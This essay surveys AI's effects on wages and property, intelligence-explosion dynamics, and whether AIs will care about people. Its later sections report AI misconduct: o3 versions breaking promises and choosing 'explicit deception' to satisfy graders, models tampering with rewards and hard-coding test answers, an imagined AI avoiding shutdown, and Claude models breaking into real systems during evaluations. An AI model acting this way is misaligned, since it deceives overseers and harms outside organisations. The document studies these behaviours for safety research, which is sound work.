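The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that computing power will always be limited and that human work doesn't use any of it. Suppose a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour of medicine or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces only $200 in an hour. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine.

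Many readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it. If average income reached $10 million a year, people might willingly pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

In the example with the meals, this means assuming that the AI is short of chips. It then can't use the person's land to run more computers, so it won't bid much for the land. Smith accepts that his argument fails if AI's owners can easily turn more energy into more computing, because they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He thinks bottlenecks other than energy make this less likely. For example, the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, while energy prices have changed little.

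Smith reposted the essay on his blog Noahpinion two years later and stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not guaranteed. He also wrote that the essay could be read as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres use. Such limits would protect people through law rather than trade.

Chips are scarce now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* cites an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million leading AI agents at once, while the world has several billion workers. But it also reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is a problem for Smith's argument. Restrepo showed that after AGI, a worker earns roughly what the computing needed to replace them is worth. If a job needs a thirteenth as much computing each year, the value of each unit of computing must rise 13-fold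 a year to keep the wage steady. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast. The fall in cost may slow, and it doesn't yet apply to work that AI can't do, such as most nursing.

### Barnett's reply

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett answers the claim that comparative advantage will protect workers. He agrees that people could always find something to do, but thinks the pay might not buy enough food. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

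His simplest model has the form

Y = A × L^a × K^b

where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. AGI that can do any job acts like a huge increase in L. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. If AGI makes the workforce ten times as large and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%, because too many workers share the same factories. If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to where they started.

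Land can't grow along with labour and capital. Suppose land's exponent in the production function is 0.1 and capital's is 0.3. If labour and capital both grow tenfold, wages fall by about 21%, and if both grow a thousandfold, wages fall by half. Better technology could offset this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but not forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

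In a world without AGI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting labor shortage pushes wages back up. Barnett points out that AIs would remove this floor if they needed less energy than people to do the same work.

His long-run argument is strong if AI can do everything, but the 20-year estimate is much less certain. In the example above, technology only has to double to cancel the effect of a thousandfold expansion on fixed land. A collapse within 20 years would therefore probably require AIs to multiply much faster than the factories and other equipment they work with.

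Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *Life after work* (2025) that most people would probably become much better off even as their wages collapsed, because they would have other income, such as returns on investments. Charles Dillon also argues in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that people may need income other than wages. All these writers therefore rely on property or public support to maintain people's living standards.

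### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whom comparative advantage did not protect. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) asked where the theory goes wrong for them. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959, according to a commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024). A horse could still pull a cart in 1959, but its work rarely paid for its keep. Feed had become cheaper, and Smith thinks the main costs were stables on expensive city land and the time people spent looking after horses.

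The 2024 essay points out that horses never traded with anyone. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal can each refuse a deal and keep making their own cloth and wine. A horse has no such choice, because its owner decides whether to feed it or sell it for meat. The analogy therefore best fits a future in which people have already lost control of their land and lives.

The best reply to the horse analogy is Maxwell Tabarrok's *What about the horses* (2025). He argues that engines beat horses by a similar margin at all their tasks, whereas AI's lead over people varies widely between tasks, which leaves room for people to specialise. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, as a farmer does when driving a tractor. People also own the AI systems, so they can spend the proceeds on things that other people make.

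Commenters especially attacked the first argument. A human body needs about 100 watts. If an AI that needs 10 watts is twice as good as the best economists and 1,000 times as good as the best programmers, it is still the cheaper choice for both jobs. People could also start another copy of the AI in minutes, while raising and training a person takes about 20 years. Ricardo's example assumes a fixed number of workers, so it doesn't account for how quickly copies could be added.

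People benefit from better tools only while human involvement adds something. Tabarrok's point about ownership is stronger. Unlike people, horses never owned stables or shares, and they couldn't vote for anyone who would protect them.

### A little sunlight

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against optimists who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap so that light could still reach Earth, it would have to give up about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would not give up even this little energy without a reason, just as Arnault would not send a stranger $77 merely because he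 could easily afford it.

People might offer to pay the AI for sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a single biscuit for $77. Arnault may want a biscuit, but he can buy one for less elsewhere. To buy their sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's theorem, which he works through with hot dogs and buns, but he objects to applying it when the stronger side wants the resources that keep the weaker side alive.

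Keeping people alive would take much less than all of Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky calculates that 8 billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, though growing their food on farms would take far more light. 800 gigawatts is roughly 2 × 10^−15 of the Sun's output, and the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune would be about a thirtieth of a cent. Yudkowsky argues that because bodies need so little energy, people's survival depends entirely on whether the AI wants them to live.

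Christiano argues that an AI might care slightly about people. Another reply is that the Arnault example assumes the AI already owns the sunlight. Arnault doesn't give strangers $77, but he doesn't rob them of $77 either, though that would make him slightly richer. Law and custom protect strangers from him even though he has no particular interest in them. The example therefore works only if nothing similar restrains the AI.

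*On Eating the Sun* argues that advanced AIs would want the Sun's energy and matter whether they competed or cooperated, but claims only that they will probably take most of it within 10,000 years. The danger may therefore be distant, but people could lose their farmland long before then. Even if the first superintelligence were content with a small solar panel, Yudkowsky expects that its developers would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one.

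### When replacing people pays

The AI in Thompson's model can tax people or take everything they have, but it can't replace them with machines. A small change to the model would add that option.

Suppose replacing people costs the AI *C* once. This covers building the machines and overcoming any resistance, minus the value of whatever it seizes. Afterwards it earns *R* a year from the same land instead of the tax *T*. With *d* as the discount factor, taxing is worth *T*/(1 − *d*) and replacement is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) − *C*. The AI does better by replacing people when

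(*R* − *T*)/(1 − *d*) > *C*

In the earlier example, a tax brought in 30 a year, while taking everything brought in 100 immediately and 10 a year after that. Suppose machines would earn 40 a year and replacing people would cost 100.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of taking everything | Value of replacing people | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 123 | 33 | Takes everything |
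| 0.8 | 150 | 140 | 100 | Taxes |
| 0.85 | 200 | 157 | 167 | Taxes |
| 0.95 | 600 | 290 | 700 | Replaces people |

Taxing people is the AI's best choice only if its discount factor is between about 0.78 and 0.90. Thompson counts on a superintelligence's patience to protect people, but a patient AI also has more reason to pay now for machines that will earn slightly more forever. Patience protects people only if they produce more for the AI than machines would on the same land, or if replacing them is expensive enough.

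Replacing people will probably also get cheaper as robots improve. At a discount factor of 0.8, the extra 10 a year is worth 50 to the AI, so it has no reason to replace people at a cost of 100, but it will have one once the cost falls below 50. A long period of peaceful taxation would therefore be weak evidence that people were safe.

The risk of failure could still deter the AI. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95, it pays the 100 whether or not the attempt works, and it gets nothing afterwards if the attempt fails. It then does better by continuing to tax people if the chance of failure is more than 12.5%.

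In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace describes a similar calculation. At first glance, a powerful AI would take people's property whenever it would gain more from the property, after subtracting what it would lose by stealing, than from anything the owners might produce. Grace once thought law would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were, but she has partly changed her mind. The protection depends on whether law can make an AI lose a lot by stealing, even if it could easily overpower its victims.

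### Treaties and battles

The settlement of North America offers some evidence on whether trade protects the weaker party. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, ask why settlers sometimes bought land from Native Americans and sometimes fought them for it. According to The American Conservative, they found that the choice depended largely on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. A summary from the International Center for Law & Economics, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, says that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare became the main way of settling disputes.

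Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* connects the change to the standing army that the United States created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who took land by force mostly risked their own lives or those of neighbours in the militia, which gave them good reason to negotiate. Afterwards, soldiers did more of the fighting and taxpayers paid for it. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties.

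Even the treaties are poor evidence that the stronger side respected property. Wood (1992) concludes in *The elasticity of force* that the US government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid. The Independent Institute estimates that the government had paid about $800 million in total by the twentieth century, or about 42 cents an acre across the 1.9 billion acres of the mainland United States. In 1820, the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for land.

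This history also bears on an argument that AIs would respect human property out of self-interest. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it, so AIs that robbed people would weaken that expectation and endanger their own property, even if human work had become worthless. But American settlers took Native land for a century while keeping strong property rights among themselves. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that tribes could occupy their land but couldn't sell it to private buyers. Settlers could easily tell whose property the law fully protected, so taking Native land didn't make them feel that their own was unsafe.

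Robin Hanson compares people living alongside advanced AI to retirees. In *Prefer law to values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), he argues that someone choosing a country to retire in doesn't need useful skills there, only neighbours who respect property. If robots used the same law among themselves as with people, people could live comfortably on what they owned. Millions of retirees live this way, but they can also vote, and many have children who work. Most workers also expect to retire one day, whereas an AI has no reason to expect to become human.

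The American case seems closer to a world with powerful AI, because the two sides had separate institutions and one grew steadily stronger. It still isn't a close match, because settlers wanted almost exactly the land that Native Americans lived on, while AIs could expand into deserts or space. On the other hand, settlers, unlike AIs, needed food and drinking water themselves, so they had no reason to make the land uninhabitable.

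Markets can also harm people without anyone breaking the law. Smith mentions that growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Distant buyers could pay more for what the land produced than the people living on it could, and secure property rights would not have saved those who owned nothing.

### Replacement costs and shared law

Better evidence about the resources needed to replace people would settle much of this dispute. Researchers could measure how much land, energy and equipment a machine needs to do a whole job, including repairs, and compare that with what a worker needs. They could also track how many people it takes to keep chip factories, mines and power grids running. If these industries still needed millions of skilled workers, an AI that killed or robbed those workers would soon run short of chips. People would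 lose that protection if robots could build and repair other robots without human help.

The other unknown is whether AIs would need human law to deal with one another. If AI companies held shares in the same firms as people, signed the same kinds of contract and used the same courts, an AI that wanted to cancel human property rights would have to separate them from everyone else's, and other AIs might fear losing their own rights next. But if AIs could inspect each other's code and enforce their own agreements, they could abandon human law without risking their own property. As AI agents start trading with each other, researchers could watch how they settle disputes and test whether they exclude a human partner when they can profit from it.

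## Whether AI can rapidly improve itself and dominate

Rivals, courts and trading partners can restrain an AI only while it isn't much stronger than they are. How long they can do so depends on how fast AI can improve AI. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next. At today's pace, that lead makes its AI slightly better. If AI research sped up twentyfold, the same three months would bring five years of progress at today's pace, and the leader might be able to disable its rivals before they caught up. If AI improved gradually, several developers would have similar systems, and governments would have time to learn from failures that people survived.

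GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that years of progress could happen in months or less. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act on the same danger (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

Even a gradual rise could be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains the test that Christiano used in an earlier dispute, which was whether the world economy would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. It now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expected the four-year doubling to come first, because whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier.

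### The feedback condition

Suppose the number of chips is fixed, so AI can improve only through better software. Let A be the quality of the software, measured by how much work it gets out of each chip. If AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles the research effort.

Two things then happen to the growth rate of A. The extra effort multiplies it by 2^a, where *a* measures the returns to effort. But the easiest ideas are gone, which divides it by 2^b, where *b* measures how much harder ideas become. So

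growth rate of A = c × A^(a−b)

where c is a constant. Growth accelerates only if *a* is greater than *b*. If *a* − *b* is 0.1, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If it is −0.1, each takes 1.07 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *a* − *b* | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 8 days |
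| 0.1 | 3.7 years | 3.2 months |
| 0 | 5 years | 6 months |
| −0.1 | 7 years | 11 months |
| −0.5 | 37 years | 11 years |

When *a* is greater than *b*, the formula makes A infinite in finite time, which only means that something outside the formula must eventually stop the growth. With a difference of 0.1, A would take about seven and a half years to become infinite, so an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense need not be sudden. Only a large difference produces a jump that could leave one system in charge.

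I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that this need not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. From agriculture to semiconductors, industries have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

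Past progress gives a rough idea of *a* and *b*. If software improves steadily while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, so *a*/*b* equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Suppose research effort triples every year. If software efficiency also triples, *a*/*b* is 1, which is the threshold. If efficiency grows tenfold, which is about 2.1 triplings, *a*/*b* is about 2.1. Published estimates of software progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, so we can't tell from them which side of the threshold we are on.

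People still do much of the research, so better software doesn't yet raise research effort one for one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents came out. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make researchers about 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase needed. They think the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out its reaching 15% soon.

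### METR inside Anthropic

The closest outside look at the feedback loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

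METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speedup was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the 1.9-fold speedup would have been only about 1.2-fold without AI's contribution.

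Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that these figures understate how much AI speeds up researchers' own work. AI doesn't directly supply more chips or data, so that work must have become far more than twice as fast. This is plausible, but it also suggests that the other inputs are already holding progress back.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no clear bottleneck. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. But Anthropic's computing power also grew during the period. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. That doesn't show that progress would accelerate if compute stopped growing, which is the case the feedback condition concerns.

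Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers can't check it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

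### What delegation does to speed

Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long, so work would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. A steady rise in the share could therefore speed up work slowly at first and then very sharply.

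Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the last few percent of human work will disappear. Many companies already have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. Anthropic's highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good for safety and that governments should regulate any process that removes it.

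### Harder ideas and weaker loops

According to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of it required more research spending than the one before. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the formula above, this means that *b* is greater than zero, which makes an explosion less likely, but *a* could still be greater than *b*.

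The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam goes further, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The gap between these two uses of the same model shows how poor the data are.

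Naam had four main objections in September:

- OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research.
- Each gain in ability bought a smaller gain in research speed.
- Keeping up the pace took exponentially more chips and money.
- There was no sign that progress was accelerating.

METR's report undercuts the last of these, at least for Anthropic. The third still stands, and Garicano and Imas's figures support it.

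Naam's second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), questions whether huge numbers of agents working in parallel would achieve as much as people expect. GovAI's warning depends partly on such numbers, because GovAI expects automation to add the equivalent of millions of researchers to today's thousands. If the speed of progress grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress only eightfold.

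### Patel's analogy with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They improved this fast partly because a computer can check answers to maths problems, so a model can practise thousands of times.

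Patel thinks AI research is similar. A researcher changes how a model learns and measures whether it learns better. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and rarely need new theory. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but Patel's friend Sholto Douglas argues that they could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas, which is something AI is very good at.

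The critic Cindy Wu answered that defining a score worth improving is harder than improving one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests several such scores. Researchers could measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it can work out general relativity when trained only on writing from before 1700.

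Wu also thought Patel had skipped over the work of producing good training data. Patel agreed that data matter. A study he helped fund compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. But the data had improved mainly through filtering and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

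Patel's reply about scores is strong, but it leaves out how much computing each measurement takes. Checking a training method means training a model, which takes much more computing than checking a proof. Small tests can also mislead, because an AI that practised only on small models would miss much of what works at full size. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress has cut the computing needed for early training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models, but 2.5 a year for the largest.

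### Chips, power and experiments

Experiments use most of the computing in AI research. By one estimate, they took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its products took up only 10%. If a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. But better researchers would choose better experiments, and more efficient software would let them run more on the same chips. Nobody knows how far these gains can go. A study of whether researchers and experimental computing can replace each other was inconclusive.

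AI could also improve only some parts of its training. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing. If AI eliminates the computing needed for one, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven improvement to cause "growth spurts", which look like an explosion until the unimproved step accounts for nearly all the computing.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but each increase needs factories, electricity and money. AI can help fund this growth by earning more, which creates a second feedback loop. That loop is slower because it depends on physical construction, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital may limit it.

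Scarce chips don't necessarily prevent domination. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more from each one (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, 2026). A shortage that slows everyone down could therefore leave fewer rivals to stop the leader.

Faster AI research might also not produce generally capable AI. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who trains open language models, predicts that AI will become superhuman at engineering computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the resulting models very different in kind. If he is right, AI could transform its own training and still be bad at running or seizing a factory.

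### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed these questions in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel (2026) hosted in November. Erdil, who wrote *Life after work* with Barnett and now works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at 10% to 20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

Erdil accepts that better AI speeds up AI research. He doubts that, with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, this feedback loop would continue for many orders of magnitude, enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

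Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects that progress will then speed up, probably a lot, and that current weaknesses, such as needing too much data, will quickly disappear. Much of his argument depends on this last step. If automated researchers can fix the weaknesses of AI in general, the narrow engineer Lambert describes would soon have much broader abilities.

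The two men agreed that the gap between their odds was not huge and that either figure justified a serious plan. A one in five chance of an explosion before 2029 would justify much of the same preparation as a one in two chance. The lower chance gives less reason to pause immediately, and Erdil thought it was too early for a pause.

### Danger without an explosion

Noah Smith now doubts that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. In his preface to Naam's September essay, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. The danger from very capable AI would then arrive even without an explosion, perhaps a decade later. If AI improves steadily at twice its old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the progress once expected by 2040 would arrive around 2033.

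Smith is right that many of the dangers don't need a sudden jump. People could lose their influence gradually, and a terrorist could use an AI that had taken twenty years to develop. A large population of AIs could also overpower people without any one of them being superintelligent. But slower progress would still offer two protections that an explosion would remove. Developers could study fifty similar models before they built one able to take over, and a leader with a three-month advantage would have rivals almost as strong.

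### What researchers could measure

Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers. With these figures, economists could estimate *a* and *b* much more precisely.

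A company could also test this directly by giving two similar research teams the same number of chips and one month, with one team using last year's AI and the other this year's. Repeating the test with fewer chips would show how much experiments limit progress. Repeating it with each new generation of AI would show whether better AI keeps producing larger gains. The company would also have to test the resulting models on work that is hard to grade, such as managing a project, to find out whether narrow progress carries over to such work.

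A small difference between *a* and *b* would take years to detect. In the table above, the third doubling takes 5.2 months if *a* − *b* is 0.1 and 6.9 months if it is −0.1, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is far too wide to distinguish them. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. A large difference would show up sooner but leave less time to act. Companies therefore need to start measuring before AI does most of the research, and an outside auditor could publish the estimates of *a* and *b* without revealing the methods that produced the gains.

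## Whether AI systems will care about people

If AI becomes too strong for courts or rivals to restrain, people's lives will depend mainly on its goals. Today's models mostly follow instructions, refuse to help with serious crimes and treat users kindly. An intelligence explosion would be much less dangerous if stronger models behaved the same way. But this good behaviour is hard to interpret, because a model whose only goal was high scores would also behave well whenever it thought somebody was checking.

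### Descendants or invaders

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about whether AI systems will care about people and about the speed of AI progress. According to Patel, a crux of their discussion was how AIs that "swamp humans in population size and cognitive power" would treat us, and how much it matters that today's AIs seem pretty nice. Kokotajlo expects misaligned AIs to be in charge within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, though he doesn't think it likely that everyone will be dead by then. Erdil is more optimistic, partly because he thinks superintelligence is further away.

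They also discussed whether superintelligence would be more like our descendants or like invaders. Children usually outlive their parents and end up running everything, but parents rarely see this as a conquest, because their children learned from them and mostly wish them well. Invaders formed their aims elsewhere and owe the residents nothing. Like children, AI models learn from people, since their training text includes much of what people have written about kindness and duty.

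Neither children nor invaders are a very good comparison for AI systems. Children inherit a capacity for affection that evolved over millions of years, but a model has only what it acquired in training. Developers can also watch a model's behaviour and correct it, while invaders arrive with their aims already fixed.

Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* describes an AI, Agent-4, that cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. It wants to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. One objection is that today's models have a much wider mixture of drives, many of them connected to human ethics, and it isn't obvious why training would remove the ones that protect people and keep the rest. The worry is that training a model to do research strengthens the drives that help with research, which rarely include concern for strangers.

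AIs might also become less kind as they gain power. An AI that was kind only to get something from people would have no reason to stay kind once it could take it without their consent. Even a sincerely kind AI might face choices unlike any in its training, such as whether to leave people in charge when it could govern better.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI doesn't need human motives to be safe, as long as it follows instructions in the situations that matter. For example, an AI might refuse to kill for a reason no person would recognise, and this would be enough if it refused every time it could kill. Carlsmith accepts that strange motives make it harder to know in advance whether the AI will keep refusing.

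### Siding with the grader

When a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that follows its developers and a model that seeks good grades behave the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks about what its grader rewards and what other people want. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. The researchers then compared the two copies' behavior.

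The researchers could have put these claims in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. One model they tested this way reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing a coding task. The table lists how often it broke the promise.

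| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 for the late version. In one run, the late version remembered that leadership considered broken commitments a serious failure. It reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, called its plan "explicit deception", and carried it out. The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader in a second test, where the model could finish its work only by falsifying regulatory reports.

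Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with preferences that had no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model chose the grader's supposed preference more often as training went on, even when it conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented EU law. Its choices between those three changed much less, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever it read. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average effect of the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

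These results come from one training run of one family of models, and mostly short programming tasks. Safety training might have made o3 side with its grader less often, or only made this harder to see. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Perhaps Olmo's training didn't produce grade-seeking, or the method might have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either.

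The experiment shows that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it predicts will earn a good grade, but it doesn't show that the model would hurt anyone to get one.

### Why training might produce grade-seeking

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a reward, but this doesn't necessarily make a model want rewards. Someone who has never tried a drug doesn't crave it, however much they would enjoy it. If a model never thinks about its grader, training can't strengthen such thoughts, and the model might simply learn good programming habits.

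*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including seeking reward.

To see why, suppose training has 30 steps, and each step doubles the strength of every habit that would have scored well on that step's task. If all the tasks are of one kind, the habit suited to that task and the habit of asking what the grader wants both double 30 times, so whichever started out stronger stays ahead. If the steps cover ten kinds of task equally, each specialised habit doubles only three times, while asking what the grader wants still doubles 30 times. It would overtake the others even if it had started a million times weaker. Real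 training strengthens only what the model tries, so a rare habit would need longer to take hold. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which enough variety of tasks similarly lets grade-seeking dominate, even when it starts out very unlikely.

But variety would also strengthen a habit of doing what the user really wants, if every grader rewarded it. Grade-seeking gains an advantage over honest help when graders make mistakes. If 3 of the 30 graders in the example reward cheating and penalise honest work, grade-seeking doubles three more times than honest help does, so its strength relative to honest help grows eightfold.

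Models do learn to exploit such mistakes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four games with hidden loopholes, including one where they could tamper with their own reward. The models often learned to cheat without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists similar behaviour in current AIs, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program. It describes this misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a general drive to score well. Developers can at least address it by finding and removing faulty tasks.

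### Why Claude models entered real systems

The security incidents of 2026 provide evidence from long tasks with real victims. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems. Each model was supposed to find a secret in a practice target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

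In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases, which the company then considered closer to operational failures. The models had often written that the internet they could see was simulated, and Anthropic took these statements at face value. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

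The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software on a public site and got into a security company's database. Other copies of Mythos 5, which Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time.

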